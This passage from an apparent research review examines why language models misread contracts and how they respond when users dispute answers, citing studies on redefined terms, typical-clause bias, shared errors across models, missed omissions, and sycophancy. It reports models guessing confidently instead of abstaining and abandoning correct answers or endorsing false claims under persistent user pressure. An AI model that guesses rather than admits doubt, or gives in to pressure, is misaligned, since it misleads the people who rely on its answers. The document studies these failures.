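These numbers are uncertain because models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. Wrong keys are a particular worry in a study of stable errors, because a model that gives the right answer every time would be counted as stably mistaken. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the 20 questions with made-up vocabulary, 13 of those from contracts and 3 of those from Reddit communities' glossaries. One author then reviewed 27 questions, 17 of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed. Ten keys held up, 14 questions were invalid or lacked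 support in the source, and 3 were borderline. In one contract question, the key listed user guides among the things the licensee had no rights to, although the contract explicitly granted rights to the documentation.

That sample leaned towards disputed questions, so probably less than half of the whole set is defective. Removing the 14 bad questions also left the count of 93 unchanged. The results on made-up vocabulary therefore look fairly reliable. The contract results look less reliable, since six of the nine contract questions reviewed were among the 14.

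It is also unclear how often a missing definition matters in ordinary work. Wu and Xiao designed their questions to test the edges of definitions. When they added definitions to two existing contract benchmarks, scores rose by at most 0.3 percentage points on CUAD's clause extraction and 1.1 on ContractNLI. Many questions about a contract have the same answer whether or not the reader has looked up the defined terms.

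### The pull of the typical clause

Language models tend to fill gaps with whatever is usual, and applying a word's everyday meaning is one example. Arbel and Hoffman, two law professors, tested this tendency on whole clauses in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) by hiding one important clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts. Six models read the rest of the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose among four possible outcomes. They picked the one that matched the hidden clause 87% of the time. In a smaller test with three contracts, the models scored 88% and a group of lawyers and judges scored 59%.

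The models did best on documents that follow a template, scoring 98% on promissory notes and 95% on credit facilities. They did worst on terms that parties negotiate individually, scoring 67% on registration rights (an investor's right to have its shares registered for public sale) and 61% on indemnification (one party's promise to cover the other's losses).

Arbel and Hoffman then had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models were right on 93.6% of the clauses that followed it and 59.8% of those that didn't. Together with the overall score, these figures imply that about a fifth of the clauses were unusual and that they accounted for nearly three-fifths of the errors. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the sorting is rough, because experts might disagree about what is usual.

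The models did more than recite boilerplate, or they would have got almost none of the unusual clauses right. But they also relied heavily on what they expected a contract to say. In the three-contract test, models given only the contract's title still chose the right outcome 68% of the time.

Assuming the standard clause helps with drafting, because a person who asks a model to supply a missing assignment clause usually wants the standard one. A checker, though, has to find the clauses that aren't standard. One licence in Arbel and Hoffman's set let the licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent, and all six models answered as if consent were required. If nine in ten contracts contain the usual version of a clause, a reader who always assumes that version will be right 90% of the time but will miss every contract that needed attention. Shin's results for Japanese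 contracts suggest the same difference between drafting and checking. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better at drafting from agreed terms than at reviewing clauses, though Shin scored the two tasks differently.

A checker normally has the clause in front of it, so the problem may be less severe in practice than in the experiment. But a model that receives only a few retrieved passages doesn't have the rest of the contract, which puts it in much the same position as Arbel and Hoffman's readers.

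A conspicuous detail elsewhere in the document can mislead a model too. In one test contract, a manufacturer had made bottles that a tea company then refused to take. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, models correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but they never chose the right price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the contract price, which appears in section 1. The human readers did far better on this question.

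Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the earlier question of whether the tea company had to pay at all. Most of those who got it wrong assumed that only a signed purchase order could create a duty to pay, which is common but wasn't how this contract worked. Experience leads people, too, to assume that a contract contains the typical clause.

### When every model makes the same mistake

All six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of the five they all chose the same wrong answer. The correlation between any two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. In Wu and Xiao's tests with made-up vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

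The overlap was also high on the Reddit questions, at 70% against an expected 30%, but that result deserves less weight because most of the Reddit answer keys that Wu and Xiao checked lacked clear support. A bad key makes every model look wrong on the same question.

This overlap seems to conflict with the tests on scientific and mathematical papers, where several models together found more errors than the best one alone. The cause of the error may explain the difference. A second model may well catch a wrong cross-reference on page 60 that the first overlooked, but if a term's definition is missing, both models lack the same information and have learned the same everyday meaning. Wu and Xiao caution that some questions may simply be hard for every model, and they can't separate that from the effect of local meanings in their data. Even so, agreement between two models about an unusual contract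 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Clauses that aren't there

A missing clause gives the model even less evidence of a problem. Every clause in a services agreement may be fine even though the liability cap is missing, so the reply "no issues found" looks the same as it would for a complete agreement.

Fu and colleagues found that models spot inserted lines far more reliably than deleted ones, and they suggest that a reason is attention, a mechanism current language models rely on. As a model processes each token, it compares that token with the earlier ones and draws information from those that match best, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to match.

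The researchers tested the idea by putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing. Scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because placeholders also show where the deletions are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for a person too.

A model's ability to find a planted sentence in a long text is a poor guide to how well it notices missing lines. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, had a perfect score at finding a planted sentence in texts of the same length, but its F1 on missing lines was 14.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71.2%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for contracts, where the usual problem is a single missing clause.

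Fu and colleagues tested two of the models both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised their scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document. The researchers suspect that the models were copying out the original in their reasoning to compare it line by line. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Two 2026 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Fox and colleagues, found that models still had more trouble with omissions, so the weakness persists, but neither study shows how large it is in the newest models.

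### Why training rewards a guess

In the cases so far, the model had little evidence that its answer might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, propose a reason models also answer when they are uncertain.

Their account starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model learns them well. A birthday follows no pattern. A model that has read thousands of obituaries knows what a date of birth looks like, and will produce a plausible one for a person it knows nothing about. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting error rate:

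$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are wrong. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the model's own probabilities would missort valid and invalid statements in a test with equal numbers of each. The fraction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. If the model can't tell the right date from the others, err_iiv is close to one half, and a well-calibrated model would then be wrong almost every time it was asked.

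A related result links the error rate to how often facts appear in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The second stage of training could in principle teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong one or "I don't know". The expected score for answering is

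$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

which beats 0 even if p is only 5%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits doubt.

Suppose a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the probability that the model is right, the expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the break-even point is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain and score 0.

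Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. As a result, a model can rank higher despite making more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On this test, o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, but its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

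### How often current models admit doubt

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues (2026) also tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, the model just answered. In the other, it answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy and net scores they report.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right, with check (%) | Wrong, with check (%) |
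|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Three of the four models almost never declined to answer a question, though they got 28% to 47% of the questions wrong. The consistency check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

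These were trivia questions, answered without web search. This kind of check works only when a model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. It would catch the three different birthdays but would have missed many of DeepSeek's errors on redefined words, which were the same all ten times.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better to decline every question. The simplest version of the incentive argument has trouble explaining this, because models that guessed only because the scoring rewarded it should have adapted when the rules changed. Either the habit of answering is hard to switch off with an instruction, or the models overestimate how often they are right.

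A newer result shows the same pattern. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The second stage of training may damage calibration. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Both findings can be true because calibration depends on the questions. Wu and Xiao's questions were also multiple-choice, but when they involved redefined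 words, the model's confidence was no guide to whether its answers were correct.

### Are the incentives really to blame?

Some researchers doubt that better scoring could solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that some baseline rate is guaranteed. OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, answers that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

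That example shows that a system can avoid false statements by refusing most questions, but it works because the program can check whether a question is on its list. A model that receives the reporting clause without Exhibit A has no such list.

Other critics agree that training rewards guessing but blame benchmarks less. Developers also train models on human preferences, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites evidence that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If this preference is the main cause, new scoring rules for benchmarks would leave much of the problem unsolved.

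The most direct test of the incentive account so far is inconclusive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some from before the second stage of training and some from after. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before and 56.7% after. This doesn't show that rewards caused the rise, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will try harder to produce a citation when asked for one.

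To separate ignorance from incentive as causes of fabrication, Naboulsi asked some questions that had a real but obscure source the model was unlikely to know, and others that had no source. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It didn't, and Naboulsi's verdict on whether incentives explain fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

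*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly that kind, though not with citations. The researchers gave models partial credit for "I don't know" during training. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So rewards can change how readily a model guesses. It is still unknown whether benchmark scores led commercial models to guess in the first place, because their developers don't publish the rewards they use.

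### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

There is some evidence that models carry a signal of doubt and answer anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models just before they produced their first token. The researchers took each model's highest score for any token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model is about to answer.

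This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about what they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The rate ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of the models' components. Those in earlier layers push towards answering, while others in later layers push towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. Amplifying the later components, even a thousandfold, left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, so low strength alone doesn't explain the failure. A small additional program that used the activity of all these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more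 often than was possible using the model's own margin.

For some of the test questions, the dataset's creators had removed a document needed for the answer. The remaining text visibly fails to answer those questions, whereas the reporting clause seems to answer the question asked of it, so a model may have no hidden uncertainty for such a program to detect. Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't cover these errors, because it includes only mistakes that someone could judge from the prompt and the response. A better scoring rule wouldn't necessarily prevent them either. If a model gives 95% probability to the broad reading of "Trademarks", it should answer even when a mistake loses 9 points, because the break-even point is 90%.

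## What happens to the answer when the user says it is wrong?

When a user says an answer is wrong, models drop some right answers and correct some wrong ones, so whether objecting helps depends largely on how many of the disputed answers were right. The best current models rarely abandon a right answer after one objection, but several recent models still do if the user keeps arguing. There is very little evidence from contracts or other expert documents.

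### Losses and repairs

Researchers measure the effect by asking a question with a known answer, challenging the model's reply whether or not it is right, and recording the final answer. The cave rate is measured on the questions the model first got right, and the correction rate on those it first got wrong. A study that reports only one of the two can mislead. A model that never changes an answer has a cave rate of zero, but it would also never correct the 1 March date it gave the manager in the services agreement example.

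Some answers would change without any objection, because models vary from one run to the next and a second request gives them another attempt. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) accounts for this with a matched control. It replays the same conversation up to the first answer, then continues once with a line of pressure and once without it, so the difference can be attributed to that line. Few of the other studies have such a control, so their cave rates probably include some answers that would have changed anyway.

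In the FlipFlop experiment, an early test of this kind, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged their answers in five different wordings. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes weren't completely random. Accuracy still fell because the models had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

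*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) separately measured how often models changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered algebra and medical questions, and the researchers then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Of all responses, 43.5% changed from wrong to right and 14.7% from right to wrong. Because these are shares of all responses, they depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with, and they don't show what share of wrong answers the models corrected or what share of right answers they abandoned. About nine in ten changes in algebra were from wrong to right, compared with only about half in medicine.

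Small details of the script can affect such results a good deal, so a gap of a few points between two sycophancy studies probably means very little. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval's prompts and found that part of the effect it had attributed to the timing of an objection came from whether the objection named an alternative answer. In another test, they moved the instruction about answer format from the objection into the original question. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19 points in one small model and fell by 8 in another. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, and they put more weight on the contrast between the models than on either figure.

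### Room to reason

Laban and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which leaves a model little space to work through a question again. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how much the limit matters.

Lee tested four small open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and OLMo-2 7B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The model first had to pick a letter immediately. Lee then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model reply freely up to a token limit, and recorded its final choice. A limit of 96 tokens allows about 70 words, and 1,024 tokens nearly 770.

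| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | First answers right (%) | Cave rate (%) | Correction rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
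| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

Longer replies mainly helped the models correct wrong answers. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's correction rate rose from 12% to 43%, while its cave rate rose by only about 5 points, so a 1.3-point loss in accuracy became a 5.7-point gain. All three gains for the Qwen models with 1,024 tokens are statistically significant. The changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be noise. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has results only for 96-token replies, and its accuracy barely changed.

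Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from the objection. The models had to choose their first answer without any written reasoning, and the longer reply was their first chance to reason in writing. Lee's study can't separate the two effects because it has no condition in which a model gets 1,024 tokens but no challenge. Many current products already reason before they first answer, so they would presumably gain less from reconsidering.

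The study also shows that conceding in words is a poor guide to whether a model changes its answer. About 80% of OLMo-2's full-length replies on MMLU opened with a concession such as "You're right", but the model gave up only about 20% of its right answers. Qwen3-4B never conceded in words while keeping a right answer. When Lee made OLMo-2 respond to the challenge immediately with a letter, it changed none of its answers, right or wrong, so a test using only that format would have missed the changes it made in full-length replies.

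A model seems more likely to abandon right answers, too, when its reply runs out of space. Even at 1,024 tokens, about 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies hit the limit. The model abandoned 39% of right answers in those replies, compared with 12% in the complete ones. Harder questions probably also produce longer replies, so the cut-off may not fully explain the difference.

### When it pays to object

Lee gives a simple rule for whether challenges raise or lower accuracy overall. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the cave rate. The share of wrong answers is 1 − a, and challenges repair a proportion c of them. They also spoil a proportion k of the right answers. The change in accuracy is therefore

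$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Setting this to zero and solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

Below that accuracy, challenging every answer helps. Above it, the practice does more harm than good.

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with full replies, a is 0.66, c is 0.432 and k is 0.136. Out of 1,000 questions, the model first gets 660 right and 340 wrong. After being challenged, it corrects about 147 of the wrong answers and abandons about 90 of the right ones, for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 points. The break-even accuracy is 0.432/0.568, or about 76%.

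Now suppose a model has the same two rates but gets 95% of its first answers right. If a user challenged 1,000 of its answers, the model would correct about 22 of the 50 wrong ones and spoil about 129 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy would fall by 10.8 points because the model had very few errors to correct.

Real rates may not carry over this way. Qwen3-4B did much better on the easier ARC questions, with a cave rate of only 3.6% and a correction rate of nearly 50%. At those rates, a model that was right 95% of the time would lose only about 0.9 points. A stronger model may well have a cave rate lower than either of these, so the 10.8-point loss illustrates the formula and doesn't predict how current models would perform.

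The same arithmetic helps explain why accuracy fell most on legal questions in Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment. It fell by 30 points on yes-or-no questions about consumer contracts and by 16 on another yes-or-no task, checking whether summaries were accurate. The models weren't noticeably more likely to give up a right answer on the legal questions, doing so 49% of the time compared with 48% for the summaries. But the reported rates imply that they first got about 82% of the legal questions right and only around 70% of the summary questions, so they had more right answers to lose.

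In ordinary use, a in the formula is the accuracy of the answers that the user disputes. If a lawyer objects only when something looks wrong, perhaps half of the disputed answers are right, even if the model is right 95% of the time overall. At the MMLU rates, challenging those answers would raise their accuracy by about 15 points. Asking "are you sure?" after every answer is much worse than challenging only the suspicious ones, at least with a model that is usually right.

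### Can the losses and repairs be separated?

A model that corrects its mistakes when challenged but never gives up a right answer would be useful. Lee looked at the models' internal activity to see whether correcting mistakes and giving up right answers have a common source.

One experiment trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activity just before its first answer to predict which right answers the model would later abandon. The model's confidence alone predicted this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.797 for Qwen3-4B with full replies, and adding the probe raised this to 0.841. The probe helped in three of the four runs. Even among right answers to which it had given at least 90% probability, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11%.

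Lee used another probe to test more directly for a shared tendency. Lee trained it only on wrong answers, using the model's internal activity after the challenge but before the reply, to predict whether the model would keep or correct each one. Lee then applied the probe to right answers. If a general readiness to change drives both correction and caving, the probe should also predict when the model would abandon a right answer.

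When replies were short, a model's internal activity before it replied helped predict whether it would change its answer, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69 in all three models tested. This improved on what confidence alone could predict. When the models had 1,024 tokens, the internal activity added nothing. It was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the models wrote afterwards. A model that has to answer quickly seems to follow a general inclination to change or keep its answer, but reasoning can lead it to a different decision.

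Lee also tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Lee derived the pattern by comparing cases in which the model had kept a right answer with cases in which it had caved. At a strong setting, steering reduced Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy didn't improve, because the model now rarely changed its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Steering had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and in OLMo-2 it worked no better than a random pattern.

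One refinement is to steer only when the first answer is probably right. Lee used a classifier to decide when to steer, and the best version raised accuracy by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. So the main obstacle, at least for Qwen3-4B, is the classifier's frequent errors about which answers are right. Simply telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference with 96-token replies.

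These results don't rule out more selective steering. To save time, Lee mostly tested steering on immediate answers with no reasoning, where the probes suggest caving and correction are hardest to separate. The one test with free replies used OLMo-2 and 256 tokens.

### When the user claims to be an expert

Lee's challenge included no claim about who the user was, but people who dispute an answer about a contract often say they are lawyers. Older models gave such claims great weight.

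*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on two versions of 1,302 multiple-choice questions, one neutral and one in which a supposed expert in the subject confidently endorsed a wrong option. This isn't quite a challenge, because the claim came with the question and the model had no earlier answer to defend. But the neutral version is a useful control.

GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong option 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. Its confidence averaged 95% in those wrong answers, compared with 87% in its right answers to the neutral questions. A user who relied on confidence to judge whether the model had been swayed would have been misled.

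GPT-5 chose the expert's option only 4% of the time (47 answers), and even that overstates how often it deferred to the expert. It had made 35 of those 47 mistakes in the neutral version too. Of the 1,201 questions it answered correctly in the neutral version, it got only 10 wrong when the false claim was present, a cave rate of 0.8%. The same calculation gives about 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A user's claim to expertise may influence a model less than the alternative answer offered with it. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested eight kinds of challenge. The one that changed the fewest answers overall came from a user who claimed to be an expert and said the model was wrong, but offered no alternative.

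### When the user keeps objecting

Li and colleagues also took questions that nine reasoning models had answered correctly and challenged the models repeatedly, sending all eight challenges in random order. Eight of the nine models held their answers better than GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer at some point on only 6% of these questions.

Claude 4.5 was the exception. It had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, at 95%, but gave a wrong answer at some point on 52% of the questions it had first got right. In about half of those cases, it stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer, so whether the user ended up with the right answer could depend on when they stopped arguing. Because every conversation began with a right answer, the study can't show whether the steadier models were also slower to fix their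 mistakes.

Medical questions gave worse results. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with four rounds of pushback, which began with mild confusion and ended with open scepticism about AI. GPT-5 kept 83% of its diagnoses of difficult cases through all four rounds, but only 17% of its answers to yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

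On the research questions, GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, the reverse of the FlipFlop experiment's result. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models defend wrong answers more confidently than right ones. The models' tendency to settle on "maybe" could instead explain the pattern, because "maybe" is hard to argue against and may often have been wrong. A change from "yes" to "maybe" also counted as giving up the answer, so some of these changes were hedges.

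Models find it even harder to keep saying that none of the available answers is right. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) suggested one new answer at each turn instead of showing all the options together. On clinical cases from JAMA journals, this lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 2.3 points when it had a right answer to defend, but its score fell by 29.5 points when the correct response was "none of the above".

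When models did abandon "none of the above", they often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This is worrying for document checking. A model may correctly report that a contract has no liability cap, and the user may then ask whether clause 14 is one. If the model behaves as it did in the clinical test, it may well say yes.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Another language model played a user who falsely believed something, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The simulated user wrote a new argument after every reply and never backed down. The study counted the tested model as having collapsed if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

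| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 (%) | Collapsed by turn 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |

These figures include questions on which the model's first reply did not state the correct fact (between 2% and 8% of questions, depending on the model). Leaving them out barely changes the results.

Few real users would object 24 times in a row, so the figures for turn 5 are more relevant to office work. Even those figures come from tests with a simulated user who argued skillfully. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the questions by turn 5 instead of 50%. Emotional arguments were the most effective, weakening the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5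 judged the replies, including its own, and a human agreed with 86% of its verdicts in a sample of these conversations.

The models often still had the right answer when they gave in. In 83% of DeepSeek's collapses, the correct fact appeared in the reasoning it wrote just before conceding. The models were steadier on another set of questions, which tried to get them to endorse stereotypes. On those, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed only about 20% of the time by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to resist stereotypes but don't give them equivalent training to hold on to a fact.

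More pressure doesn't always produce more caving. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports tests of five models that handle both images and text. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the average rate of sycophancy in its written reasoning fell from 37% under a single push to 11% under repeated pressure. Across the models, claims of authority worked better than social pressure on the first push but worse when the pressure continued.

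### The newest models

Most of these models now have newer versions. The best recent evidence comes from engineering. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model first solved the problems itself. In a separate test, it received a student's correct solution with a message insisting that the solution was wrong. The student said that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

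This is close to document checking, because the user hands over sound work, insists it contains an error, and asks the model to find it.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Correct solutions confirmed despite the student's objection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 78.0 |
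| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0 | 46.5 |

Some of these failures happened because the model couldn't solve the problem, so Apostolakis and colleagues also looked separately at the problems each model had solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution on 1.6% of those problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, on half.

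A model's skill at solving problems was a poor guide to how often it confirmed correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second of the thirteen models at solving problems but seventh at confirming correct solutions. From Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, the share of problems solved rose by 3 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions confirmed rose by 28.

The test never has the student calmly ask whether the correct solution is right, so some of the rejections could be ordinary false alarms, like those from the models in Panda's tests that flagged nearly every clean set of accounts. Each model also had only one attempt per problem, and reasoning-effort settings varied. These limitations cast little doubt on the best results, since a model that confirms 98.5% of correct solutions under pressure can't be raising many false alarms, but they make the cause of the worst results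 uncertain.

A model that holds up against one objection may still give in during a long argument. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model in June 2026, describes it as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 still gave in to a persistent user on 74% of Tang and colleagues' factual questions. Both findings can be true, because Sonnet 4.6 might have done worse.

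Simple tests no longer distinguish between many recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small set of sycophancy questions, some of which check whether a model retracts its answer after pushback. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model, method and question type, the rate of sycophancy was zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that retracted answers after pushback, and only with one of the two methods. A developer could truthfully report a score of zero on such a test for a model that would give in to the user in a longer conversation.

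### Legal and technical documents

There is little direct evidence on how models respond when a user challenges their reading of an expert document. The consumer-contract questions in the FlipFlop experiment come closest for law, but the models date from 2023 and were limited to 200 tokens per reply. The truss problems are current and technical, but each is a short exercise with a diagram. Neither test has a model read a long agreement, answer a question about it, face an objection and then go back to the text.

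Models may find it somewhat harder than average to defend their answers on legal questions. In the tests by Celebi and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the false expert's option on 8% of the professional law questions, roughly double its overall rate, and GPT-4 chose it on 93%. These questions test knowledge of the law, though, and the model has no document to consult.

A model may defer to a client in a legal consultation even if the client never objects to an answer. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, found that models adopt the client's account of events and then use their legal knowledge to support it. The advice can look competent even though the model never tested that account. The same could happen to a contract manager who begins with "the other side is clearly in breach." A test that asks a question and then challenges the answer wouldn't detect this, because the model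 never changes its answer.

Models may do worse on private documents than on standard questions. Most models in the truss test defended solutions to textbook problems more firmly than solutions to problems the researchers had written, with a gap of 19 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that familiarity with published problems might be the reason, though they didn't test this. If they are right, models would also defend answers about a newly negotiated contract less firmly.

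The other finding, from Wu and Xiao, concerns missing definitions. Lee's models could correct an answer by reasoning because the information they needed was in the question or their training, but a longer reply can't recover a definition that the model was never given.

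## Why does a model concede without re-examining the claim?

A model can apologise, change its answer or recheck the source without doing the other two. In the Termination Date example, the model apologised and changed the date but never consulted clause 1. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 usually conceded in words but kept most of its right answers.

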